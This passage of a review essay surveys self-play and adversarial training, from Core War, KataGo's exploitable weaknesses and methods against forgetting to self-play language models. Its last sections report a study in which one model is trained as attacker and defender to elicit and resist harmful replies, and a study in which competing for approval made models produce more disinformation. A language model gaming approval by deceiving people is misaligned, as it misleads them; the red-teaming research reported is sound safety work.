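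This convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run and became visible only when the researchers combined many of them. The trend they fitted implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on, partly because of the design. When a program faces all earlier champions, each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition and so changes the objective less.

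Kumar and colleagues had not expected separate runs to become more alike, and that design feature does not explain why they did. The rise in general skill may explain some of it, because two programs that beat most of the same test opponents must have similar lists of scores, even if they win in different ways.

A follow-up, *DEI* (2026), used four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic and let them share their best programs after each round. With the same total number of model calls, the mixed group produced programs that did better against unfamiliar opponents than those from groups of four copies of one model. Variety among the models writing the strategies therefore helped, in addition to variety among opponents.

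### Which abilities last?

Success against unfamiliar warriors is still success at Core War. An older experiment at OpenAI tested whether an arms race also produces abilities that are useful for other tasks. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained neural networks to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, while seekers earned the opposite. At the start of each game, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move. Nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps, but six stages emerged:

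| stage | who changed | new strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | hiders | build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 3 | seekers | use ramps to jump into shelters |
| 4 | hiders | move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 5 | seekers | climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| 6 | hiders | lock every box before building |

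The second stage began after about 25 million games and the fifth after about 380 million. The strategies accumulated more than they cycled, since hiders in the sixth stage still built shelters and locked the ramps. The number of stages also depended on how varied the surroundings were. Only two emerged when the researchers removed the walls and fixed the number, shapes and positions of the boxes.

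Baker and colleagues then gave the networks further training on five new tasks. They compared them with networks that started from scratch and with networks that had learned by exploring, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They also compared networks from each of the six stages:

| task | after hide-and-seek | change across the six stages |
|---|---|---|
| lock a box and return to the start | slightly better than both comparisons | improved steadily, by 20% in all |
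| find the right order in which to lock boxes | slightly better than both | improved |
| put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both | no clear trend |
| build a shelter round an object | same final result as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn | no clear trend |
| count boxes that have gone out of sight | slightly worse than exploring | very good at stage 1, then lost |

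The memory and navigation results are the best evidence here that an ability accumulated while strategies changed. The counting result shows that an arms race can also remove an ability. The shelter result is the most surprising, because the hiders had spent most of their training building shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned ways to represent their surroundings that helped on some other tasks, but that their skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to reuse easily.

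As with the Avida prey that became better foragers, the experiment had no comparison with unchanging opponents, so some of the benefit may have come from practice at moving around, remembering places and handling boxes.

### Go programs that lose to bad players

Go seems a good place to look for skill that holds up against any opponent. Programs that learn through self-play have faced ever stronger versions of themselves and are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested one of these programs, KataGo, by training adversaries solely to beat it. Each adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could put positions into KataGo's network and see the output, but not the weights.

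The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, choosing moves without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above human level, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

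KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. The method was simple enough that one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

Both adversaries lost at Go to most amateurs. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary, so the three form a cycle that includes one of the strongest players in the world. Tony Wang and colleagues contrast this with the spinning-top picture, in which skill should almost entirely decide contests that involve very strong players.

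The picture can still hold in a weaker form. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled players that searched for good moves or deliberately bad ones, so their samples were unlikely to include a weak player designed to defeat one particular strong player. They also warned that a training algorithm may find weak strategies that beat only the opponents it faces. KataGo may also be far from perfect play, in which case the narrow tip lies well above it. But in this weaker form, the picture is a poor guide to how easily a very strong player can be exploited.

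Ratings depend on the population, which helps to explain how KataGo can be both so strong and so easy to beat. Suppose that an amateur always loses to KataGo and always beats the adversary, and score a win as 1 and a loss as −1. If 98% of players are amateurs and KataGo and the adversary make up 1% each, KataGo's rating is about 0.97. If the three are equally common, its rating is about 0.02, hardly above the amateur's rating of 0. During self-play training, KataGo met only versions of itself, so it was not penalised for a weakness that those versions never exploited.

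### Can a defence become general?

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries each time, because a defence that stops only known attacks is of limited use. The table includes the two earlier tests by Tony Wang and colleagues. Its position counts show how many positions KataGo, or the program under test, searched before each move.

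| defence | new adversary's win rate | positions searched |
|---|---|---|
| no early passing | 96% | 4,096 |
| practice positions, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| practice positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| practice positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |

The practice positions protected KataGo from the original attack. By May 2023, that adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But training the adversary further against the defended program produced a variant that worked. Another adversary found a completely different weakness in the December 2023 version. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones and then be legally barred from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though it did less well against deeper search.

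In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary and the adversary to overcome the new defence. Both sides could beat opponents from all the earlier rounds, so neither was cycling through strategies, and both were making progress by the usual standard of an arms race. Yet a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final one, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version. The last adversary in the series also won 42% of games when the final version searched 65,536 positions per move.

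The defence had some value, because attacks on the final version needed much more training when it searched deeply. But most of the successful attacks were still variants of the ring attack that differed in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Humans find these variants about equally easy to handle. The networks seem to have learned separate responses to particular patterns, whereas an amateur learns one rule that covers them all.

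The Core War champions have not faced this kind of test. They played against a variety of human-written warriors, none of which had adapted to them. Evolving programs against one human-written warrior at a time had already produced, for almost every warrior, a program that could beat or tie with it. A champion that beats 80% of unfamiliar opponents may be just as vulnerable to a program evolved specifically to beat it.

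Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches. They trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and ring attacks beat it too. That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A learner whose only opponent shares its strengths and blind spots may have little reason to explore positions that both misjudge.

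## What do networks forget when the population turns, and which training methods hold them steady?

A network stores its answers to all opponents in the same weights, so learning to beat one opponent can erase the answer to another. For example, a network might score each position, attacking if the score is positive and defending if it is negative. The right choice is to attack opponent A and defend against opponent B. The network represents the two opponents similarly, so any update that changes B's score by 1 moves A's score by 0.3 in the same direction. Training against both might produce scores of 1.4 for A and −1.4 for B, so the weights can hold both answers. If A then disappears, further training against B might lower B's score by 5. A's score would fall by 1.5, to −0.1, and the network would then defend against A too.

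A network that stops meeting opponent A in training can forget how to beat A, because forgetting no longer makes it lose any games. A then wins when it returns. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Self-play is especially prone to it because every opponent is a version of the learner, and the learner keeps changing.

A network may lose an answer because it forgets it or because the game forces a trade-off. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, a player can't give the reply to rock and the reply to scissors at once, so switching to one means giving up the other. In a longer game, the opponent's moves often reveal its style, and a network could keep a different answer for each style, so losing one is avoidable.

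### Old versions that win again

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2022) measured forgetting in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* by saving copies of a network throughout training and playing every copy against every other. They used Connect Four and a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which the network could see the last three rounds. If training only added skill, each copy would beat all the earlier ones.

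| opponents during training | result in rock-paper-scissors | result in Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| current version only | beats the previous copy, but wins and loses by turns against older ones | improves slowly, winning 53% of games against earlier copies |
| versions from the later half of training so far | beats those versions, but loses to slightly older ones | same pattern |
| all versions so far | beats most earlier copies | beats most earlier copies |

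The middle row is the clearest evidence of forgetting. Version 80, for example, trains against versions 40 to 79 and usually beats them, but it tends to lose to versions just below 40, even though the network trained against them earlier. Once those versions leave the pool, the network is no longer penalised for losing to them.

Hernandez and colleagues were surprised to see this in Connect Four, where skill matters more than style. They suggest that the game may have cycles of its own, or that neural networks may add them to the learning process. The win rates come from one representative run of each method, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact version numbers.

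How often an old opponent returns also matters. If a new version joins the pool after every game and the learner picks its opponents evenly from the pool, early versions play far more games because they have been in it longer. After 500 games, the version that joined at game 10 has played about 3.9 times on average, and the one that joined at game 250 about 0.7 times. Hernandez and colleagues tried to correct this with a rule that favoured recent versions, but it overcorrected, and the results resembled those of training against the current version only.

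A network that keeps forgetting can still produce a useful set of saved copies. In rock-paper-scissors, sets of copies saved during training against the current version did at least as well as sets from training against all past versions. The researchers suggest that the cycling learner quickly discovered rock, paper and scissors, so its saved copies together covered all three.

### Choosing who plays whom

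Several networks trained together can divide the strategies among themselves in a similar way. Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) showed in *Pick Your Battles* that whether they do depends partly on which networks play each other. In rock-paper-scissors, the training signals from different opponents can cancel out, so a learner that faces an equal mixture of all three actions has no incentive to change.

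The researchers trained populations of four networks under nine matching rules. One game was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players could also be better or worse at each style. When every network trained against every other, they all had the same objective and tended to move through the styles together. In a ring, each network trained to beat only the next, so each had a different objective. They still changed styles, but slowly and one at a time, so the population kept covering all three.

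The matching rule also affected how the networks played. Those that trained against opponents they were losing to became harder to exploit, while those that trained against opponents they already beat became better at exploiting others but could get stuck practising against weak players.

These findings only partly carried over to StarCraft II, a far more complex strategy game. Garnelo and colleagues tested the best network from each population against a set of scripted opponents:

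| matching rule | average win rate of the best network | share of unit types the population used |
|---|---|---|
| everyone against everyone | 47% | 89% |
| a ring of three, plus one network that trains against them all | 46% | 74% |
| each network against itself | 44% | 53% |
| a ring of four | 30% | 74% |

Playing against everyone had made the networks too similar in the simple games, but here it produced the widest range of units and the highest win rate, while the plain ring did worst. A rule that works in a game with three known styles may work poorly in one where the useful styles are unknown.

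### Networks that recover ahead of time

In a cyclic game, old opponents tend to return in a regular order. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that large networks can benefit from a regular order, although they used documents rather than opponents. They trained a language model with a billion parameters on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten updates for each, going through the whole sequence five times in the same order.

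After the network trained on the first article, its predictions of that article got worse as it trained on others. During the second pass, those predictions began to improve again at around the sixtieth article. By the time the first article came round again, the network had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass, without seeing the article in between. When the researchers shuffled the order on every pass, the network did not recover early.

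The effect was much stronger in a model with 410 million parameters than in one with 160 million. It also appeared, more weakly, in large networks that started with random weights, and in some image models. It persisted with sequences of 200 articles.

Training on an article improved performance on the one before it almost as much as on the one after it, so the network does not seem to predict which article comes next. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network comes to represent neighbouring articles in similar ways, so that training on one helps with the others. The weights followed a spiral, making one full turn per pass through the articles, and moved back towards their earlier position as an old article was about to reappear.

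Networks will probably recover less when rewards reverse, for two reasons. News articles do not contradict one another, so a network can learn to predict all of them, but after a reversal the same situation requires the opposite response. The experimenters also fixed the order of the articles, whereas in self-play the learner's own changes determine which opponent comes next and how long it stays. Yang and colleagues did not test reversed rewards or self-play.

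### Keeping old opponents in training

A more direct remedy is to bring back old opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes such methods as two nested loops. The inner loop trains one network against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop determines which opponents are in the pool.

In fictitious self-play, the pool represents the average of everything the learner has played. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner starts with rock. The best reply is paper, and it is still paper against the resulting average of half rock and half paper, where it earns 0.5. After the learner plays paper again, the average is one third rock and two thirds paper, and scissors do as well as paper. If the learner chooses scissors, the average becomes 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. The latest reply keeps changing, but the average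 moves towards equal shares of all three.

That average retains information about earlier strategies. The earlier results on time averages showed that ordinary learners in zero-sum games may never play their average strategy. Fictitious self-play turns this average into a policy that the next learner trains against and that a finished player can use. In large games, neural fictitious self-play trains a network to represent this policy.

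Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, keep the past networks themselves. The method plays all the stored networks against one another, finds a Nash equilibrium among them, trains a new network against that mixture and adds it to the set. Starting from rock:

| stored strategies | equilibrium among them | best new reply |
|---|---|---|
| rock | all rock | paper |
| rock, paper | all paper | scissors |
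| rock, paper, scissors | one third each | none that gains |

In the second row, rock has no weight in the equilibrium, so the new network never trains against it. But rock stays in storage and regains its weight when scissors arrives. The set therefore retains an answer to scissors, even though no single network has to. For each game, a player draws one stored network at random according to the equilibrium probabilities.

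With neural networks, the new reply is only approximately the best one. In Hernandez and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors run, PSRO mostly improved on its earlier versions, but later versions lost to a group from about a quarter of the way through the run. Across three repeats, its saved networks did worse in that game than those from the other methods. In Connect Four, they did better than all the others. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that PSRO was slow to discover new styles in rock-paper-scissors because it rarely added a network to its set.

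The best-known pool of opponents is the league DeepMind built for AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019. The league grew to nearly a thousand networks. Main agents trained against a wide range of opponents and played the hardest ones more often. Other networks, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. OpenAI's Dota 2 system from the same year used a simpler pool, playing 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against past ones.

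A league stores networks for the main agent to train against, but after training the agent has to play without them, so its own weights must encode how to counter each one. Continual practice against the stored networks penalises forgetting, but it can't guarantee that the agent retains every counter.

### One network with many strategies

Storing separate networks is wasteful if each one has to relearn the basics. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) proposed using a single network in *NeuPL* (neural population learning). The network receives the state of the game and a list of numbers describing a mixture of opponents, and is trained to play well against that mixture. Changing the list changes the strategy, but the strategies share most of their weights.

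The opponents are also strategies from the same network. All the strategies keep training together, so practice on a new one alternates with practice on the old ones. In the earlier example, this would be like training against both A and B throughout. One conditional policy stores all the strategies, and choosing one requires the right list of numbers as input.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, NeuPL reproduced the expected behaviour of several methods. The strategy cycled endlessly when self-play was the matching rule. With the PSRO rule, the first three strategies became rock, paper and scissors, and a fourth trained against a mixture of them.

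Liu and colleagues then used a harder version, in which two players move around a small world collecting rocks, paper and scissors before comparing what they hold. Each player sees only a small area but can look for clues. Missing rocks, for example, mean the opponent has probably been collecting them. After learning to specialise in each item, the network developed a strategy of observing the opponent before choosing a reply, and later one of deceiving opponents who did this.

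They tested whether the shared weights were useful by training new networks to beat fixed mixtures of these strategies. Networks that started from random weights learned to beat a mixture of the two simplest strategies, but not mixtures of the first four or seven. Those that inherited parts of the trained NeuPL network succeeded. A NeuPL population of eight strategies also beat PSRO populations of eight separate networks, even when the PSRO networks had twice as much training.

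### Storing programs in place of weights

The memory can also be readable code. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, used PSRO's outer loop but had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each new player as a program. The prompt contained the rules and either the code of earlier programs or a description of their strategies. In some versions, the model then revised the program based on its results, or AlphaEvolve searched for improvements.

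A stored program does not change when the system writes another, so later learning cannot overwrite it. But the language model can only respond to programs that appear in its prompt. Hennes and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which programs to include. One included only programs with enough weight in the current equilibrium, which often meant just the latest program. The other always included the five programs with the most weight, which generally worked better. The researchers suggest that seeing only one opponent leads to a narrow reply. Storing old opponents is therefore not enough if training rarely uses them, as with Hernandez and colleagues' rule that favoured recent versions.

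### Averaging the weights

The form of memory that needs the fewest resources in these studies is a running average of a single network's weights. Straka and colleagues used one for an agent that plays Generals.io, a two-player strategy game in which much of the map is hidden. After each training iteration, the new average is 99.9% of the old average plus 0.1% of the current weights. Weights from about 700 iterations ago count half as much as the newest ones, and weights from 5,000 iterations ago count less than 1% as much.

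For the first few thousand iterations, the average played worse than the current network because it still contained a lot of weak early play. From iteration 4,000 on, it played better at every checkpoint in all three large runs, by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. By iteration 39,000, the lead had fallen to 32 points, or about 55% of games.

Straka and colleagues suggest that the average smooths out abrupt changes and also retains answers to opponents that the current network no longer meets. Their experiment does not separate these effects. Testing whether the average does especially well against versions of the network from a few hundred iterations earlier could help separate them. Averaging weights is also different from averaging strategies. If one network plays rock and another plays paper, averaging their weights does not necessarily produce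 a network that plays each half the time.

The agent trained only against its current self, with no pool of past opponents. It still ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial against the public, and it won 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever. Very strong play therefore doesn't always require a league. Straka and colleagues also cite a study of smaller games in which well-tuned self-play with a simple penalty matched or outperformed PSRO and neural fictitious self-play.

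### Making the current policy settle

Such penalties change the learning rule so that the current policy stops circling, which leaves fewer abandoned strategies to remember. The learner pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If it plays action i with probability xᵢ and the reference plays it with probability ρᵢ, the action's score becomes:

payoff of action i − α ln(xᵢ/ρᵢ)

An action loses score if the learner plays it more often than the reference does, and gains score if the learner plays it less often. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

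In rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, the replicator equation makes play circle around equal shares. If the reference plays all three actions equally, the penalty makes play spiral in towards equal shares. Near that point, the distance from it shrinks at rate α. A lap takes about 11 units of time, so with α = 0.1 the distance shrinks by about two-thirds each lap.

With discrete steps, the penalty also has to overcome the outward drift described earlier. Magnetic mirror descent is a method that combines a penalty for leaving the reference with one for moving too far in a single update. For a step size ε, the update in rock-paper-scissors is:

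new xᵢ is proportional to [xᵢ × ρᵢ^(αε) × e^(ε × payoff)]^(1/(1 + αε))

Near the centre, each update multiplies the distance by:

√(1 + ε²/3) / (1 + αε)

The numerator of this fraction comes from the outward drift and the denominator from the penalty. With penalty strength α = 0.1 and step size ε = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 0.8% per step. A weaker penalty requires smaller steps. If α is 0.01, the same step size makes the distance grow, and play spirals inward only if ε is below about 0.06.

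An even reference happens to be the equilibrium of this game. In most games nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, and a poor reference pulls the learner away from it. Suppose the reference is 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, with α = 0.2. Learning then settles at a compromise. Regularised Nash dynamics deals with this by making the compromise the new reference and repeating the process:

| policy | rock | paper | scissors | average win for the best opponent |
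|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting reference | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |
| after the first round of learning | 36% | 38% | 26% | 0.10 |
| after the second | 31% | 36% | 33% | 0.05 |
| after the third | 33% | 33% | 34% | 0.01 |

Another option is to keep the reference and gradually weaken the penalty. With the same starting reference, α = 1 gives 54% rock, 30% paper and 16% scissors, while α = 0.2 gives the much more even mixture in the second row. As α approaches zero, the policy approaches equal shares. The steps have to shrink along with α, or play will spiral outward again.

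Straka and colleagues' agent had a mild form of this protection. Its training included a bonus for varying its choices, which amounts to a penalty for moving away from an even mix of them. Its success is therefore not evidence that self-play works without regularisation.

### From DeepNash to Ataraxos

Stratego is a demanding test of these methods. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when that piece attacks or is attacked. A player who always used the same arrangement or bluff would soon become predictable, so good play has to be partly random.

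DeepMind's DeepNash (2022), which used regularised Nash dynamics, won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this result overstated its strength, because most strong players had left the site and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues built a rival system, but the tournament results support their view that DeepNash had not surpassed the best humans.

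Their own system, Ataraxos, has done so. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew its strategy would not change, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. He also earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

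Ataraxos used the second option, a fixed reference with a weakening penalty. For moves, the reference was to pick a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. The researchers began training with a strong penalty and a high learning rate, then reduced both. Performance was worse when they kept either one constant.

How fast the penalty weakened also mattered. If it weakened too slowly, the network's play remained underdeveloped. If it weakened too fast, the network improved quickly at first, but its choices became too predictable. It then lost much of its capacity to learn and was often easy to exploit. One likely reason is that a learner that almost never tries an action gets little evidence when that action starts being rewarded. This differs from forgetting because the network has trouble learning anything new, as well as relearning answers it has lost.

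Ataraxos also searches before each move, playing out possible continuations with its own network on both sides. This raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. The search penalises departures from the network's usual choices. Without that penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search chose moves that exploited quirks of the network and failed against other opponents.

Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash, and needed about a thirtieth as many games. The two systems never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer works. The matches against people are strong evidence that a fixed policy can withstand an expert trying to exploit it. They are a less severe test than a trained adversary, which can play millions of games against a frozen network. Researchers used such adversaries to find KataGo's weaknesses.

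### What a finished player keeps

The methods leave different things behind once training stops:

| method | where training keeps its memory | what the finished player has |
|---|---|---|
| self-play against the current version | the current weights | answers to recent versions |
| weight average | a running average of weights | a blend of recent versions |
| fictitious self-play | an average policy | a fixed mixture |
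| PSRO | a stored set of networks | a random choice among them |
| AlphaStar's league | a stored set of networks | one network that practised against many others |
| NeuPL | one conditional policy | many strategies and an input that selects one |
| Code-Space Response Oracles | a stored set of programs | one or more programs, which may adapt during play |
| penalty for leaving a reference | the current policy and its reference | a fixed mixture near equilibrium |

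A fixed mixture near equilibrium is hard to exploit, but it may gain little from weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors it gains nothing, even against someone who always plays rock.

Hennes and colleagues measured both qualities in matches of 1,000 rounds against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. The scores are wins minus losses:

| player | average score | loss to its most difficult opponent |
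|---|---|---|
| even random play, in theory | 0 | 0 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 |
| Code-Space Response Oracles with AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 |
| Code-Space Response Oracles with revision after each test | 160 | 38 |
| Code-Space Response Oracles without information about opponents | 135 | 614 |
| language model that predicts every move | 193 | 67 |

The best average scores came with some risk of losing to a stronger predictor. The version without information about earlier opponents had a good average but lost heavily to at least one program. PSRO with neural networks did poorly, which shows that storing a set of opponents does not ensure robust play if the networks in the set are poor replies.

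The trade-off is smaller in poker, where a fixed equilibrium strategy can profit from an opponent's mistakes. In 100-hand matches of a simplified game called Leduc hold'em, an equilibrium strategy won 62 points on average from an opponent who always called. The programs written with AlphaEvolve won 110 from the same opponent and lost only about 4 to the equilibrium strategy. But against an opponent who folded whenever possible, the programs won 42 points and the equilibrium strategy won 57, so adapting was not always better.

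The most successful rock-paper-scissors program ran 32 predictors in every round. It gave far more weight to those that had recently been right, and it estimated how the opponent was predicting the program's moves. Training had given it a general method for identifying opponents, so it did not need a stored answer to each one.

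## Does training against changing opponents alter behaviour outside the game?

In a contest, the action that wins changes with the opponent, but the criterion for winning stays the same. A learner could acquire a habit of taking some action, a rule for choosing actions based on the opponent, or a persistent aim to win. Outside the game, a habit of playing paper in rock-paper-scissors is useless, but an aim to beat whoever is present could affect a negotiation or a conversation with a customer.

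### Habit, rule or aim

Suppose rock-paper-scissors learners train against a series of opponents, each of which plays a single action for hundreds of rounds. After many rounds against an opponent that always plays rock, three different kinds of learner all play paper: one that repeats recently rewarded actions, one that plays whatever beats the opponent's last action, and one that works out from the rules which action will score. Their play differs only in the few rounds after each change of opponent.

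A zero-sum game also hides the difference between two aims, because a learner that aims to score points and one that aims to outscore its rival make the same choices. To separate all four, a researcher could stop the learning and change the opponent or the payoffs:

| test | habit of playing paper | rule: beat the last action | aim to score points | aim to outscore the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
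| opponent always plays rock, as in training | paper | paper | paper | paper |
| opponent always plays scissors | paper | rock | rock | rock |
| opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in turn | paper | draws every round | wins once it has seen the pattern | wins once it has seen the pattern |
| opponent plays rock, but a loss now scores 1 and a win −1 | paper | paper | scissors | scissors |
| opponent plays rock, but a draw pays both players 2, a win 1 and a loss 0 | paper | paper | rock | paper |

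The last two tests work only if the learner can take in the new payoffs. A small network trained on a single game may have no way to do so, and its failure to adjust would then reveal little about its aim. A language model can read the payoffs in its prompt. It can also attempt tasks unrelated to the game, and researchers have mostly used such tasks to test for lasting effects.

### Reasoning after self-play

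In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation over resources. One model played both sides of each game and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because one seat can have an advantage, the researchers subtracted the running average result for that seat and game before each update. Without this step, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their mathematics scores fell from 35% to 12%.

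The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. The average scores were:

| model | before training | after imitation | after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
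| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

All the large gains were in base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions reliably. The other two models gained 2 points or less.

The models used some of the same ways of reasoning in games and in mathematics. Late in training, they split a problem into cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The overlap suggests that they acquired some general reasoning skills, but it does not show which of these raised the scores.

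Bo Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Performance collapsed when the opponent moved at random, while training against a fixed language model helped at first before the gains levelled off. They attribute self-play's advantage to an opponent that keeps improving. But one of the fixed opponents, a Gemini model, won every game at the start, so the opponents differed in difficulty as well as in whether they changed. Training against a sequence of opponents saved from another run would increase the difficulty over time without letting the opponents respond to the learner.

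Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, later used the same three games and the same self-play method, but first had each model imitate a larger one playing the games. They averaged scores over 13 tests:

| model | before training | after imitation | after imitation and self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
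| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Self-play added at most 1.9 points here, and Mistral-Nemo gained nothing from the games overall. For three of the models, imitating the larger model on ordinary reasoning problems worked about as well as imitating its games. It worked much better for Mistral-Nemo, which reached 53.7, so most of the improvement did not require games. The models may already have learned from imitation what self-play would have taught them, so this does not refute the earlier result.

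The variety of games mattered more. When Li and colleagues increased the number of game families from 4 to 23 while keeping the number of recorded games constant, the smaller Qwen model's average after imitation rose from 59.1 to 63.5. *MARSHAL* (2025) and *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) also report that self-play improved reasoning on other tasks. *MARSHAL* trained models on both cooperative and competitive games.

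As with the hide-and-seek networks, these experiments show that abilities can carry over outside the game. They cannot show whether the models also acquired an aim to beat an opponent, because the mathematics problems used to test them don't involve one.

### One model as attacker and defender

Self-play can also train a model to behave in two opposed ways. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model act as both attacker and defender to make it safer. The attacker rewrote requests to draw out harmful replies, the defender answered them, and a separate model judged the result. Some requests were harmless, and the defender lost reward for refusing those, so it could not succeed by refusing everything.

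The researchers prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, and a refusal counts as neutral, the judge will not rate any of the defender's replies as harmful. If some request still produced a harmful reply, the attacker would gain by using it and the defender would then gain by refusing. The guarantee holds only if the judge is right and learning reaches equilibrium, which ordinary learning in zero-sum games often fails to do.

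Training against changing opponents made harmful replies less common but did not eliminate them. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave harmful replies to 74% of one set of adversarial requests before training and 37% afterwards. A version trained only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks, gave harmful replies to just over 50%. Both trained versions still answered about 96% of harmless requests in another test, and they did about equally well on some other safety tests.

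An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while an attacker trained through self-play, against a defender that adapted, used no tactic in more than 30%. Both attackers had the same task, so this is fairly direct evidence that an adapting opponent can keep an attacker from relying on a single tactic.

The two roles share the same weights, and only the instructions determine which role the model plays. Learning to attack did not make the model worse at refusing harmful requests. This suggests that the model learned to behave differently depending on its instructions. However, the safety tests put the model in the defender's position, where training had rewarded caution, so they do not show how it would treat another agent if it had not been given a role. Researchers could test this by having the model negotiate with another agent or delegate work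 to it, then comparing its behaviour with that of the version trained only as a defender.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for approval makes language models less honest. Two models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people who chose between them. The model then trained on the version most of them preferred. In one variant, it also learned to predict what each person thought of the two versions.

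The researchers tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to flag problems. In the variant with predictions, the share of texts it flagged changed as follows:

| problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
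| disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Qwen's disinformation rate rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, while Llama's fell on the same task.

The models also became modestly more persuasive. Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of its untrained version, but its sales pitches won only 50.5%, so the extra misrepresentation in them, about 13 cases, up from 9, made the pitches almost no more successful. Llama's pitches improved more, and real people preferred them to the untrained version's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

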